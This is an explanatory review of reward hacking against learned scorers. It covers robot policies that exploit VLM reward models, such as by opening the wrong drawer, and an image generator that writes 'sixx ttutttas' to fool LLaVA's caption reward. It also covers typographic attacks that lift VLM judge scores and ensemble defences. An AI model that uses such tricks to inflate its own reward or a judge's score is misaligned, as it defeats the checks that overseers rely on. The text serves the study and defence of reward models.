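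In simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy on recorded episodes and the success of policies trained on its scores. They conclude that the benchmark is a useful guide to performance in training. However, they compared only versions of one VLM, taken before fine-tuning and at several stages of it. The correlation shows that a half-trained scorer is worse than a fully trained one, but it is weak evidence of whether two good scorers are equally hard to exploit.

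### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Progress is hard to label in a failed attempt. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a cup and drops it, people may disagree on whether the final score should be 0.2 or 0.6, but they will agree that an attempt that got the marker into the cup was better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train on failures that have no progress label.

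Their model, Robometer, is a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Their dataset has over a million attempts from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. In training, the model sees an instruction and two videos and predicts which video fulfils the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

- A successful attempt and a worse attempt at the same task.
- Videos of two different tasks, where the one that doesn't match the instruction should lose and show zero progress.
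- A successful video and a version of it that partly runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

The model also estimates progress at every frame. In a successful video with $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$. If an eight-frame video runs forward to frame 6 and then backwards to frame 3, the target rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. When Robometer rewards a policy, it normally takes one video as input and gives its progress estimate as the reward. The comparisons therefore affect the reward only indirectly, by changing the network that produces the estimate.

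Liang and colleagues first measured accuracy on 976 recorded videos from three institutions, none of which had been in the training data. One test checked whether scores rose over time in successful videos. Another checked whether the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

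| Robometer's training | Order of frames | Order of attempts ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The frame-order test, like the main comparison in *TOPReward*, uses only successful recordings. The three versions score almost the same on it, although the last one is much better at telling good attempts from bad ones. On Liang and colleagues' videos, TOPReward scored 0.40 for frame order and 0.13 for the order of attempts.

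RoboReward's 4B model reached a $\tau$ of 0.50 for the order of attempts, and Robometer reached 0.64. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that 75 and 82 percent of pairs were in the right order. Part of Robometer's lead may come from its finer scale, since a scorer with only five levels produces more ties, and a tied pair adds nothing to $\tau$. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it reached 0.55, so much of the lead seems to come from Robometer's larger dataset.

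On a real robot, training policies with Robometer's reward raised success at putting a bowl on a table from 20 to 85 percent in about 45 minutes, while RoboReward 4B raised it to 55 percent. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 percent and RoboReward left it at 20. Each figure comes from 20 trials. An attempt ended when the reward model classified it as a success, so a false positive both rewarded the wrong behaviour and cut the attempt short.

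### Raising the bar for "yes"

The remaining methods each address a narrower fault. *VLAW* addresses a success judge that was too optimistic. The judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on real attempts, decided which simulated attempts a robot policy should learn to imitate. A world model generated these attempts. It is a video generator that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot took certain actions.

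The researchers labelled 40 videos by hand. When they asked the judge for a plain yes or no, it gave these answers:

| What happened | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 | 7 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 44 percent of the failures. The harm from this error rate depends on how often the policy fails. Before training, the policy could draw a circle on a whiteboard in 22 percent of real attempts. If 500 simulated attempts succeeded at the same rate, there would be 110 successes and 390 failures. The judge would accept about 75 of the successes and about 173 of the failures, so about 70 percent of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

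Requiring a "yes" probability above 0.8 significantly reduced false positives on these videos. However, it can't recover the seven missed successes and may add to them. A model that answers with the likelier of two words is in effect already using a threshold of 0.5, and raising that threshold can only turn a "yes" into a "no".

These figures measure accuracy on recorded video. After two rounds of policy training, average success on five real tasks rose from 46 to 87 percent, compared with 75 percent for a policy that imitated only its real successes. But this is a mild test for reward hacking, because the policy copied attempts the judge had accepted and had only two rounds to drift toward the judge's errors. The researchers also didn't train a policy without the threshold, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

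The world model had a similar bias. A version fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. After the researchers added the policy's own attempts, including failures, to the fine-tuning data, this fell to 1 in 20. No judge could have caught these errors from the video, because the generated video showed a success.

### Premature success, drifting scores and the wrong end of the hammer

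Demo2Reward, by Gumbsch and colleagues, searches for better-worded instructions for VLM judges that report success too early. On clips from three demonstrations of a simulated robot placing a can, the new wording reduced the false positive rate from 26 percent to zero, but the share of successes the judge recognised also fell, from 100 to 69 percent. The search had used those same clips, so these results are probably better than they would be on new ones. Policy training gives better evidence. Over three runs, a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot did about as well with this reward as with ground truth. Some of the best wordings are factually wrong. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceives it as red.

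*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses scores that change during training. If researchers keep updating a reward model as the policy reaches new situations, the same moment in a video can get very different scores at different points in training. Repetitive tasks are a problem even for a fixed score. If an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, every position would need to score higher than the one before, which is impossible once the agent returns to the start.

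To solve this, Chen and colleagues add a second reward that compares the current image with a slightly earlier one and gives 1 for progress, −1 for regress and 0 if the comparison is inconclusive. In policy training, the success rate for milking a cow in Minecraft was 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for an earlier VLM method. However, they evaluated the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline. An agent could also exploit the second reward by repeatedly retreating slowly enough for the comparison to be inconclusive, then advancing quickly to earn a reward.

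*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) addresses a problem with rewards that a language model writes as computer code. If researchers pick the code whose policy completes the task most often, they may get a robot that drives in a nail with the handle of the hammer. *CoRe* instead picks the code that agrees best with a VLM's preferences between videos, and adds a second reward learned from the same preferences. Its policies learned faster or better than those of earlier methods on ten simulated tasks. But the simulations made the robot arm or its gripping tools invisible to the image-based reward models, which isn't possible with a real camera. An invisible arm can't block the view of an object or appear to line up with its target when it doesn't, so these tests exclude such tricks.

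### Policies that exploit the trained scorers

In their bowl experiment, Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had done something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward's training had directly targeted this fault, using relabelled videos meant to make its scores depend on the instruction.

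RoboReward also did badly when Gumbsch and colleagues used it to train policies on four simulated tasks. The policies did not reach meaningful success on any task, while those trained with ground-truth rewards reached peak success rates of about 60 to 80 percent. The researchers suspect false positives were a major cause. Another possible cause is that RoboReward was trained only on videos of real robots but had to judge simulated ones.

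Luo and colleagues designed *CriticHack* to test directly for reward hacking. Their simulated robot has to open one drawer and leave another closed. Training on Robometer's scores increased both success and wrong-object failures in all five runs. Five runs trained on the simulator's record of task completion increased success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The additional failures therefore came from Robometer's scores and were not a normal side effect of learning to open drawers.

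RoboReward 8B did no better. Over three runs, success rose by 5.9 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points, about two for each additional success. The success rate alone would have suggested that training had worked.

Robometer was trained on pairs of videos showing different tasks, which should have prevented this. The training may have failed to do so because two videos picked at random from a million usually differ in the room, the robot and the objects. A model can therefore match such a video to its instruction without identifying which of two drawers the robot opened.

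The problem also appeared with the training method that Robometer's developers recommend. The policy receives a penalty for every step and Robometer's progress estimate as a reward, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. If the step penalty is larger than the progress reward, a false success also lets the policy avoid the penalties for continuing.

Appearance seems to matter too. Policies trained with re-rendered images succeeded about as often as those trained on ordinary Robometer scores (18.3 against 17.5 percent), but had fewer wrong-object failures (10.8 against 24.2 percent of attempts). The margin of error on that difference is 10 points, so its size is uncertain. The problem could not be detected from how far a policy had moved from its starting point, since policies trained on rewards without this fault had moved about as far.

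*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, calls research on how far a policy can train against a learned scorer "largely undeveloped". Claims that a scorer is robust usually come from its own developers. The survey describes a test in which the scorer used in training rates the finished policy, and then a panel rates it. A policy that has only learned to get high scores from the training scorer should pass the first check and fail the second.

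However, a panel of similar reward models might miss the drawer problem. In *CriticHack*, policies trained on RoboReward's scores also got higher scores from Robometer, even though wrong-object failures increased more than successes. Luo and colleagues could see the problem because the simulator recorded which drawer the robot had opened.

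## Image generation rewarded by a captioning model

A robot simulator can record which drawer was opened, but a person or another model has to check whether a generated picture shows six turtles. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a VLM for this check. The generator learned to draw scenes that it had failed to draw before. But when prompts asked for a specific number of animals, it learned to write an approximation of the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

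### Denoising as a series of actions

The generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, is a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding noise to real images and having a network learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and removes a little at a time (here over 50 steps) until it reaches the finished picture, $x_0$. At each step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner image $\mu_\theta$ from the current one and the prompt $c$, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise $\epsilon$:

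$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon.$$

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more probable, so the algorithm needs to know how probable each action was. For a whole picture this is impractical to compute, because a vast number of noise paths could have led to it. For a single step it is easy, because the result follows a bell curve around $\mu_\theta$. Black and colleagues therefore treat each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the only reward, $r$, comes after the last step. Their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), follows the gradient

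$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

Suppose the network predicted 0.50 for one number in the image, $\sigma_t$ is 0.10, and the sampler drew 0.58. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the prediction is $(0.58 - 0.50)/0.10^2 = 8$. Training moves the prediction up toward 0.58 if the finished picture received a positive reward, and down if the reward was negative. DDPO normalises rewards separately for each prompt, so a reward is positive when the picture scores above the running average for its prompt.

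The same $r$ multiplies every step. When a picture scores well, training reinforces all 50 steps, including those that contributed nothing to the score.

### Scoring a picture by its caption

The reward for matching the prompt has two parts. LLaVA, an open VLM, receives the picture and the question "what is happening in this image?" BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, then compares LLaVA's answer with the prompt. It uses a language model to turn each word (or piece of a word) into a vector. The recall version, which DDPO uses, finds the closest match in the caption for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities:

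$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; u_i \cdot v_j,$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the prompt's vectors and the $v_j$ are the caption's, all scaled to length 1.

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and the caption is "eight turtles on a beach". "Turtles" matches perfectly, and "six" might have a similarity of 0.85 with "eight", so the average, which is the reward, is 0.93. A caption with the right number would get 1.00. (These numbers are invented, and real vectors also depend on the surrounding words.) A wrong count therefore lowers the reward only slightly. Extra words in the caption have almost no effect, because the average includes only the words of the prompt. The caption "a cartoon of six turtles" scores about as well as "six turtles".

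Black and colleagues write that RLAIF inspired this design, citing Bai and colleagues' work on language models. But LLaVA only describes the picture, without seeing the prompt, and the judgement comes from a separate comparison of that description with the prompt. Black and colleagues use the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for another of their rewards, an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings.

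### Dolphins on bikes, mostly as cartoons

The training prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. During training, the pictures came to match the prompts much better. The original model had never succeeded at some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that this prompt would probably not have improved if they had trained on it alone, since no picture would have earned a useful reward. It improved because the model learned about bike riding from other animals.

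The improvement also carried over to prompts outside the training set, including new animals, everyday objects and new activities, as in "a duck taking an exam". For the caption reward, the evidence is a set of sample pictures. Black and colleagues quantified generalisation only for the aesthetic reward.

Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although neither the prompts nor the reward specified a style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Animals doing household chores probably appear more often in cartoons than in photographs, so the generator may have learned from its training data to associate these scenes with that style. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case the reward favours them. Comparing LLaVA's scores for cartoons and photorealistic pictures of the same scenes would test the second explanation.

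A cartoon dolphin on a bike satisfies the prompt, so rewarding it is not a false positive. The prompt allows the drift toward cartoons because it doesn't specify a style. This drift is a problem for anyone who wanted a photograph or wanted the generator to keep its range of styles.

### Alignment scores up, variety down

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, measured this loss of variety. They trained the same version of Stable Diffusion with DDPO but rewarded it with CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture.

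They preferred CLIPScore because the caption reward was unstable. They made 768 pairs of pictures that differed only in the last of 20 denoising steps, so that people could not tell them apart. CLIPScore almost always scored both pictures within 0.01 of each other. BERTScore often differed by more than 0.01 within a pair, while a whole training run raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Averaging over many pictures removes much of this noise, so a rise in the average can still be real, but the reward for any one picture is a poor measure of small improvements.

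For variety, Hu and colleagues used the inception score. A classifier predicts a label distribution $p(y \mid x)$ for each picture $x$, and the score compares it with the average distribution $p(y)$ over all pictures:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y))\big).$$

KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The score is 1 if every picture gets the same prediction, and 2 if half the pictures clearly belong to one class and half to another. Hu and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder as the classifier.

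| Prompts and measure | Original model | DDPO | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and activities: variety | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| Animals and activities: CLIPScore | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.375 |
| Coloured fruit and vegetables: variety | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Coloured fruit and vegetables: CLIPScore | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Objects in relation, such as "on": variety | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |
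| Objects in relation, such as "on": CLIPScore | 0.298 | 0.313 | 0.318 |

The CLIPScores come from prompts held out of training. DDPO reduced variety on all three kinds of prompt. For the coloured fruit and vegetables, variety fell the most and the score on new prompts hardly rose. In the sample pictures, every DDPO image of an animal had become a cartoon, and the backgrounds of the other pictures tended toward a single colour.

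The cartoons appeared without LLaVA, so a quirk of LLaVA's captions can't fully explain them. It could still contribute, and CLIP may have a similar bias toward cartoons.

Hu and colleagues blame the use of a single reward at the end of denoising. If cartoon-like pictures of a bear washing dishes score higher, DDPO reinforces the steps that set the style along with the steps that put the bear at the sink. They instead denoise a picture part of the way, make three finished versions from that point, and train on the contrast between the best and the worst. The versions already share a rough layout and style, so the difference in reward can't come from those. In tests of each part of the method, the branching was the part that preserved variety.

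The remedy prevented most of the loss for the animals, but only about a third for the fruit and vegetables and a quarter for the objects in relation. This may be because training starts with the last 14 of the 20 steps and gradually extends back to the first. By the end, the versions share only their starting noise, so style can again affect which one wins.

The scores for variety and alignment both depend on CLIP, which also supplied the reward. Hu and colleagues therefore asked 80 people which of three pictures best fitted the prompt, and they preferred the new method's pictures for all three kinds of prompt. This supports the finding that alignment improved, but the raters didn't judge variety.

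### Stopping early, or changing the algorithm

Black and colleagues observed overoptimisation but chose not to study it, calling it an important area for future work. When they rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, the generator at first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced nothing but noise. For each method, they looked through the checkpoints and took their published samples from the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate. The samples therefore show what DDPO can do when a person decides when to stop, and leave out what further training would have produced.

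Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, looked for causes in the training algorithm. They argue that judging only the finished picture ignores the step-by-step nature of denoising and makes it easier to overfit the reward. Their algorithm, TDPO, adds a small network called a critic, which predicts the final reward from each intermediate image. The reward for each step is the difference between the actual final reward and the critic's prediction. If the finished picture scores 7.0 and the critic predicted 6.6 at some step, the reward for that step is 0.4. TDPO also updates the generator after every denoising step instead of after batches of whole pictures.

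The other suspected cause is primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit what it learned early in training. Zhang and colleagues sorted the critic's neurons into active ones and dormant ones, which produce no output. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found dormant neurons harmful and recommended resetting them. In this case, resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimisation worse, as did resetting all the neurons, but resetting only the active ones helped. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that dormant neurons keep the critic from fitting an imperfect reward too closely. The version of the algorithm that resets active neurons is called TDPO-R.

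To measure overoptimisation, the researchers trained on one reward model and scored the pictures with another. At the same training reward, TDPO and TDPO-R scored higher than DDPO on the second model, and TDPO-R also did better than a version of TDPO with a KL penalty. Making DDPO update as often as TDPO sped up its learning but worsened the overoptimisation, so frequent updates alone do not explain the advantage. However, the second reward model may share errors with the first.

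The experiments used aesthetic and human-preference scores, not captions. More importantly, neither TDPO nor branching changes which pictures score highest. They affect how training reaches those pictures and what else changes during training. If the scorer gives its highest reward to a wrong picture, a better algorithm may still find it.

### "Sixx ttutttas"

Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals. The generator produced lettering that loosely resembled the words of the prompt instead of drawing the right number. In their published example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above a picture of eight turtles. The lettering misled LLaVA about the number of animals, and the picture earned its reward. Black and colleagues show this in sample pictures but don't report how often it happened.

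Stable Diffusion v1.4 renders text poorly, so it probably did not start out writing "six turtles". A few early pictures may have contained letter-like shapes that moved LLaVA's caption closer to the prompt, and training would then have made such shapes more common. Drawing exactly six animals is hard for this generator, and near misses receive nearly equal rewards, so lettering may have been the easier way to raise the score.

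The caption comparison could reward lettering even if LLaVA made no mistake. If LLaVA had correctly answered that the picture shows some turtles under the words "six turtles", the caption would contain both words of the prompt, so recall would still be close to 1. Asking LLaVA to count the animals would avoid this problem, but LLaVA could still mistake written words for the things they name.

### Why written words fool these models

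Goh, Olah and colleagues had found the same weakness in CLIP two years earlier, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to recognize written words. The researchers then found individual neurons that respond to the same idea in different forms. According to an OpenAI blog post, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI named such tricks typographic attacks, and they require only pen and paper. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note with the word "iPod".

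This is unsurprising, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, and a caption for a photo of a bakery often repeats the word on the shop sign. Reading the sign is a good way to find the right caption, and nothing in that training teaches the model to distinguish a word from the thing it names.

LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how much of CLIP's tendency to be misled by written words LLaVA inherits. They photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. They also made a clean version of each photo by covering the word.

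| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model used inside LLaVA | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

The two LLaVA models have the same encoder, so much of the difference between them seems to come from the size of the language model. Training data matters too. Ten CLIP models of the same design, trained on different datasets, ranged from 68 to 92 percent when the word was visible.

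### Are newer scorers still fooled?

Choosing between a clock and a taxi is easier than scoring a picture, and a stray word on a sticky note is not the same as the prompt itself. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, ran a test much closer to the turtle case. They asked VLMs to score how well 500 generated pictures matched their instructions, then wrote the instruction on each picture and asked again. They also tried changes with no meaning, such as a black border. These are the average scores for indoor scenes:

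| Judge | Original picture | Instruction written on it | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 2.30 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.98 |

Writing the instruction on the picture raised the average score from every judge. It doubled LLaVA's score but raised GPT-4.1's by only 6 percent, slightly more than adding a border did. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose more with the border than with the text. For the newer GPT models, then, written text is one of several ways to raise the score slightly. But reinforcement learning doesn't need a large gain. DDPO compares each picture's score with the average for its prompt, so a small, reliable advantage is enough to push the generator toward pictures that have it.

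Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes, but this reduced the average gain from the written instruction only slightly, from 5.8 to 5.3 percent.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) show in *QuISE* that how well text in an image misleads a VLM depends heavily on the choice of words. GPT-4.1-mini answered 99 percent of questions correctly on Westerhoff and colleagues' photos with the words visible, but only 55 percent on a benchmark where a VLM had written misleading text to suit each picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from about 89 to 17 percent, and InternVL3.5-8B got less than 5 percent on the harder benchmark. A generator in training is more like the VLM that tailored its text to each picture, because it keeps whatever raises its score.

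The VLMs in these two studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, and neither study trained a generator against them. The exploit may therefore be harder to find now, but it remained in every scorer they tested. Newer generators can also spell, which removes one obstacle Stable Diffusion v1.4 faced. Generators can exploit a reward without lettering too, as *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found high-scoring visual artifacts under every type of reward it tested.

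Lu and colleagues also propose a defence that needs no access to the model's internals. It finds text in the picture that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture. This corrected 68 to 75 percent of the errors caused by the attacks. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the harder benchmark rose from 55 to 77 percent.

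With this defence, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80 percent of its usual performance on ordinary questions that require reading a sign or label. An image reward would have the same problem with a prompt such as "a shop sign that says OPEN", where the lettering is part of the task.

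## Image generation rewarded by several models at once

Developers often train image generators on several scores at once, because a picture that wrongly gets a high score from one model may not get one from another. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a generator on three very different scorers, first one at a time and then with two combined. The combination helped, but malformed objects such as duplicated limbs appeared under every reward because none of the scorers reliably penalised them.

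### Three scorers and their distortions

The generator was Janus-Pro-1B, a small open model that builds a picture patch by patch. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used the training set from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that trained the same family of models on a combination of rewards.

HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures, and it predicts how much people will like a picture. GDino uses the object detector Grounding DINO to look for the objects named in the prompt. ORM is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and its score comes from the probability it assigns to its answer.

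| Reward | What it measures | What the pictures became |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | How much people would like the picture | Oversaturated, with vivid backgrounds and less accurate objects |
| GDino | Whether the named objects are there | Simple scenes centred on the objects, less varied and less realistic |
| ORM | Whether the picture matches the prompt | Much the same as with GDino |
| HPS and GDino | Both | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

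These distortions follow from what each score leaves out. The landscape behind a dog doesn't raise a detector's score, so training on that score doesn't teach the generator to draw one. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same effect with GenEval, an automatic check of properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. Training on GenEval alone often produced simplified pictures with no background.

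### Checking with scores not used in training

Hong and colleagues did a cross-metric audit, tracking eight scores throughout training, including those a given run was not optimizing. If only the training score and closely related scores rise, the generator has probably learned to produce what that scorer rates highly rather than to make better pictures.

Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for having the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM did the reverse. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which Hong and colleagues never used as rewards, did not rise consistently in any run. Combining HPS and GDino produced steadier but moderate gains. In the HPS-only run, scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

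A cross-metric audit is easy to run, but it works only if the second score has different weaknesses from the first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2. The reward kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated from about step 160. Yet three scores not used in training were all higher for the HPSv2-trained model than for the original: ImageReward (1.34 against 1.27), PickScore (22.62 against 22.42) and an aesthetic score (6.20 against 6.13). An audit using only these scores would have missed the problem. They also predict what people like, and they probably share some of HPSv2's bias towards strong colour. GenEval, which checks objects instead, fell from 62.9 to 59.3.

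### Malformed objects under every reward

Hong and colleagues found faults in the pictures generated under each of the four rewards, such as tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people with extra limbs, and a human body with the head of a bear.

To test whether scorers detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but people judged one clean and the other malformed. A scorer received 1 point for giving the clean picture a higher score, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise.

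| Scorer | Clean higher | Tie | Malformed higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did about as well as chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the malformed picture more often than not, so training on it could push a generator toward malformed objects. GDino and ORM gave both pictures the same score on more than 70 percent of pairs, and were right about three times in four on the rest. A detector, for example, gives full credit for a racket whether or not the racket is bent.

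ArtifactReward is the researchers' own scorer, which they built to detect these faults.

HPS does much better on some other collections of flawed pictures. On the artifact test in the MJ-Bench benchmark, HPS-v2.1 chose correctly on 93.5 percent of pairs, excluding ties, and an aesthetic score on 92.5 percent (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*). Hong and colleagues' pairs may contain subtler faults, which could explain the difference. A good result on one collection did not mean that the scorer would notice the faults in another.

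### Ways of combining scores

An ensemble turns the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of several reward models into a single reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to do this. One is to take the mean, $\bar R$. Another is to take the minimum, so that a picture scores well only if every model rates it highly. The third is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

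$$R = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2,$$

where the sum divided by $k$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In this invented example, three scorers rate three pictures of a dog, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Picture | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean less variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
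| Dog with five legs, which only C notices | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Dog with two tails, which no scorer notices | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The mean ranks the five-legged dog above the normal one, because A and B overrate it by more than C marks it down. The minimum and the variance penalty rank the normal dog higher. But all three methods give the two-tailed dog the highest reward. Its scores from the three models are similar, so the variance penalty is close to zero.

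In one of Hong and colleagues' pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", none of the three reward models scored the clean picture higher than the malformed one. HPS gave the clean picture 0.23 and the malformed one 0.29, ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.00, and GDino gave both 0.90. No weighted average of the three scores would favour the clean picture, and neither would the minimum.

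Designers also have to put the scores on a common scale. In the published examples, HPS stays between about 0.2 and 0.35, while GDino and ORM can reach 1, so the minimum of the raw scores would usually be the HPS score. If the scores are summed instead, and two pictures have the same GDino score, their ranking depends only on HPS. GDino tied on most of the test pairs, which may be why training on HPS and GDino together still produced HPS's strong colours.

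*GARDO* avoids the problem of scale by using ranks, and treats disagreement between scores as a warning sign. It trains on a single reward, such as legible text, and uses an aesthetic score and ImageReward only as checks. For each picture, it computes the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on the two checks. A picture that beats 95 percent of the batch on legible text but only 20 and 30 percent on the checks has a gap of 0.70. *GARDO* applies a KL penalty only to the pictures with the largest gaps, about a tenth of them. It reports that training on a weighted sum of the three scores instead improved text much more slowly. But the two checks would probably miss many malformed objects, because scorers of the same kinds had accuracies of only 0.42 and 0.68 on Hong and colleagues' pairs.

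### What ensembles did for language models

Research on language models had already found that ensembles help, but only to a limited extent. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. They also mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

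They first tested the ensembles by generating up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picking the one with the highest score. They saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it still occurred with the mean when the data contained wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

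The result is encouraging for errors that depend on a reward model's random seed. Models trained with different seeds won't all overrate the same answers by accident, so when one gives an answer too high a score, the others often score it lower. The experiment provides less evidence about errors that every copy learns from the data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors of that kind using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more on the output of a trained policy, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

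Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked best. In one summarisation test, the researchers used either an ensemble or a single reward model to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The picks won 90 percent of the time with separately pretrained models, 87.3 percent with models that shared their pretraining, and 85.3 percent with a single model.

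The policies still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. After training on an ensemble, about half of one policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference dataset. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles signal uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where all members can be wrong in the same direction.

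Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, and later methods reduce this by sharing parts. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that put several small scoring heads on one shared model or average the parameters of several models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a drawback to sharing, because models with more in common are more likely to make the same mistakes.

HPS, GDino and ORM differ in design, training data and purpose far more than five copies of one model do, but they all missed the same fault because none of them was built to check whether a racket is straight. Adding scorers helps with a fault only if at least one of them can detect it, and even then the benefit may not last through long training. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that adding HPS to GenEval delayed shortcuts and made them less severe, but that they could still take over eventually.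 It recommends stopping training early.

### Building a scorer for malformed objects

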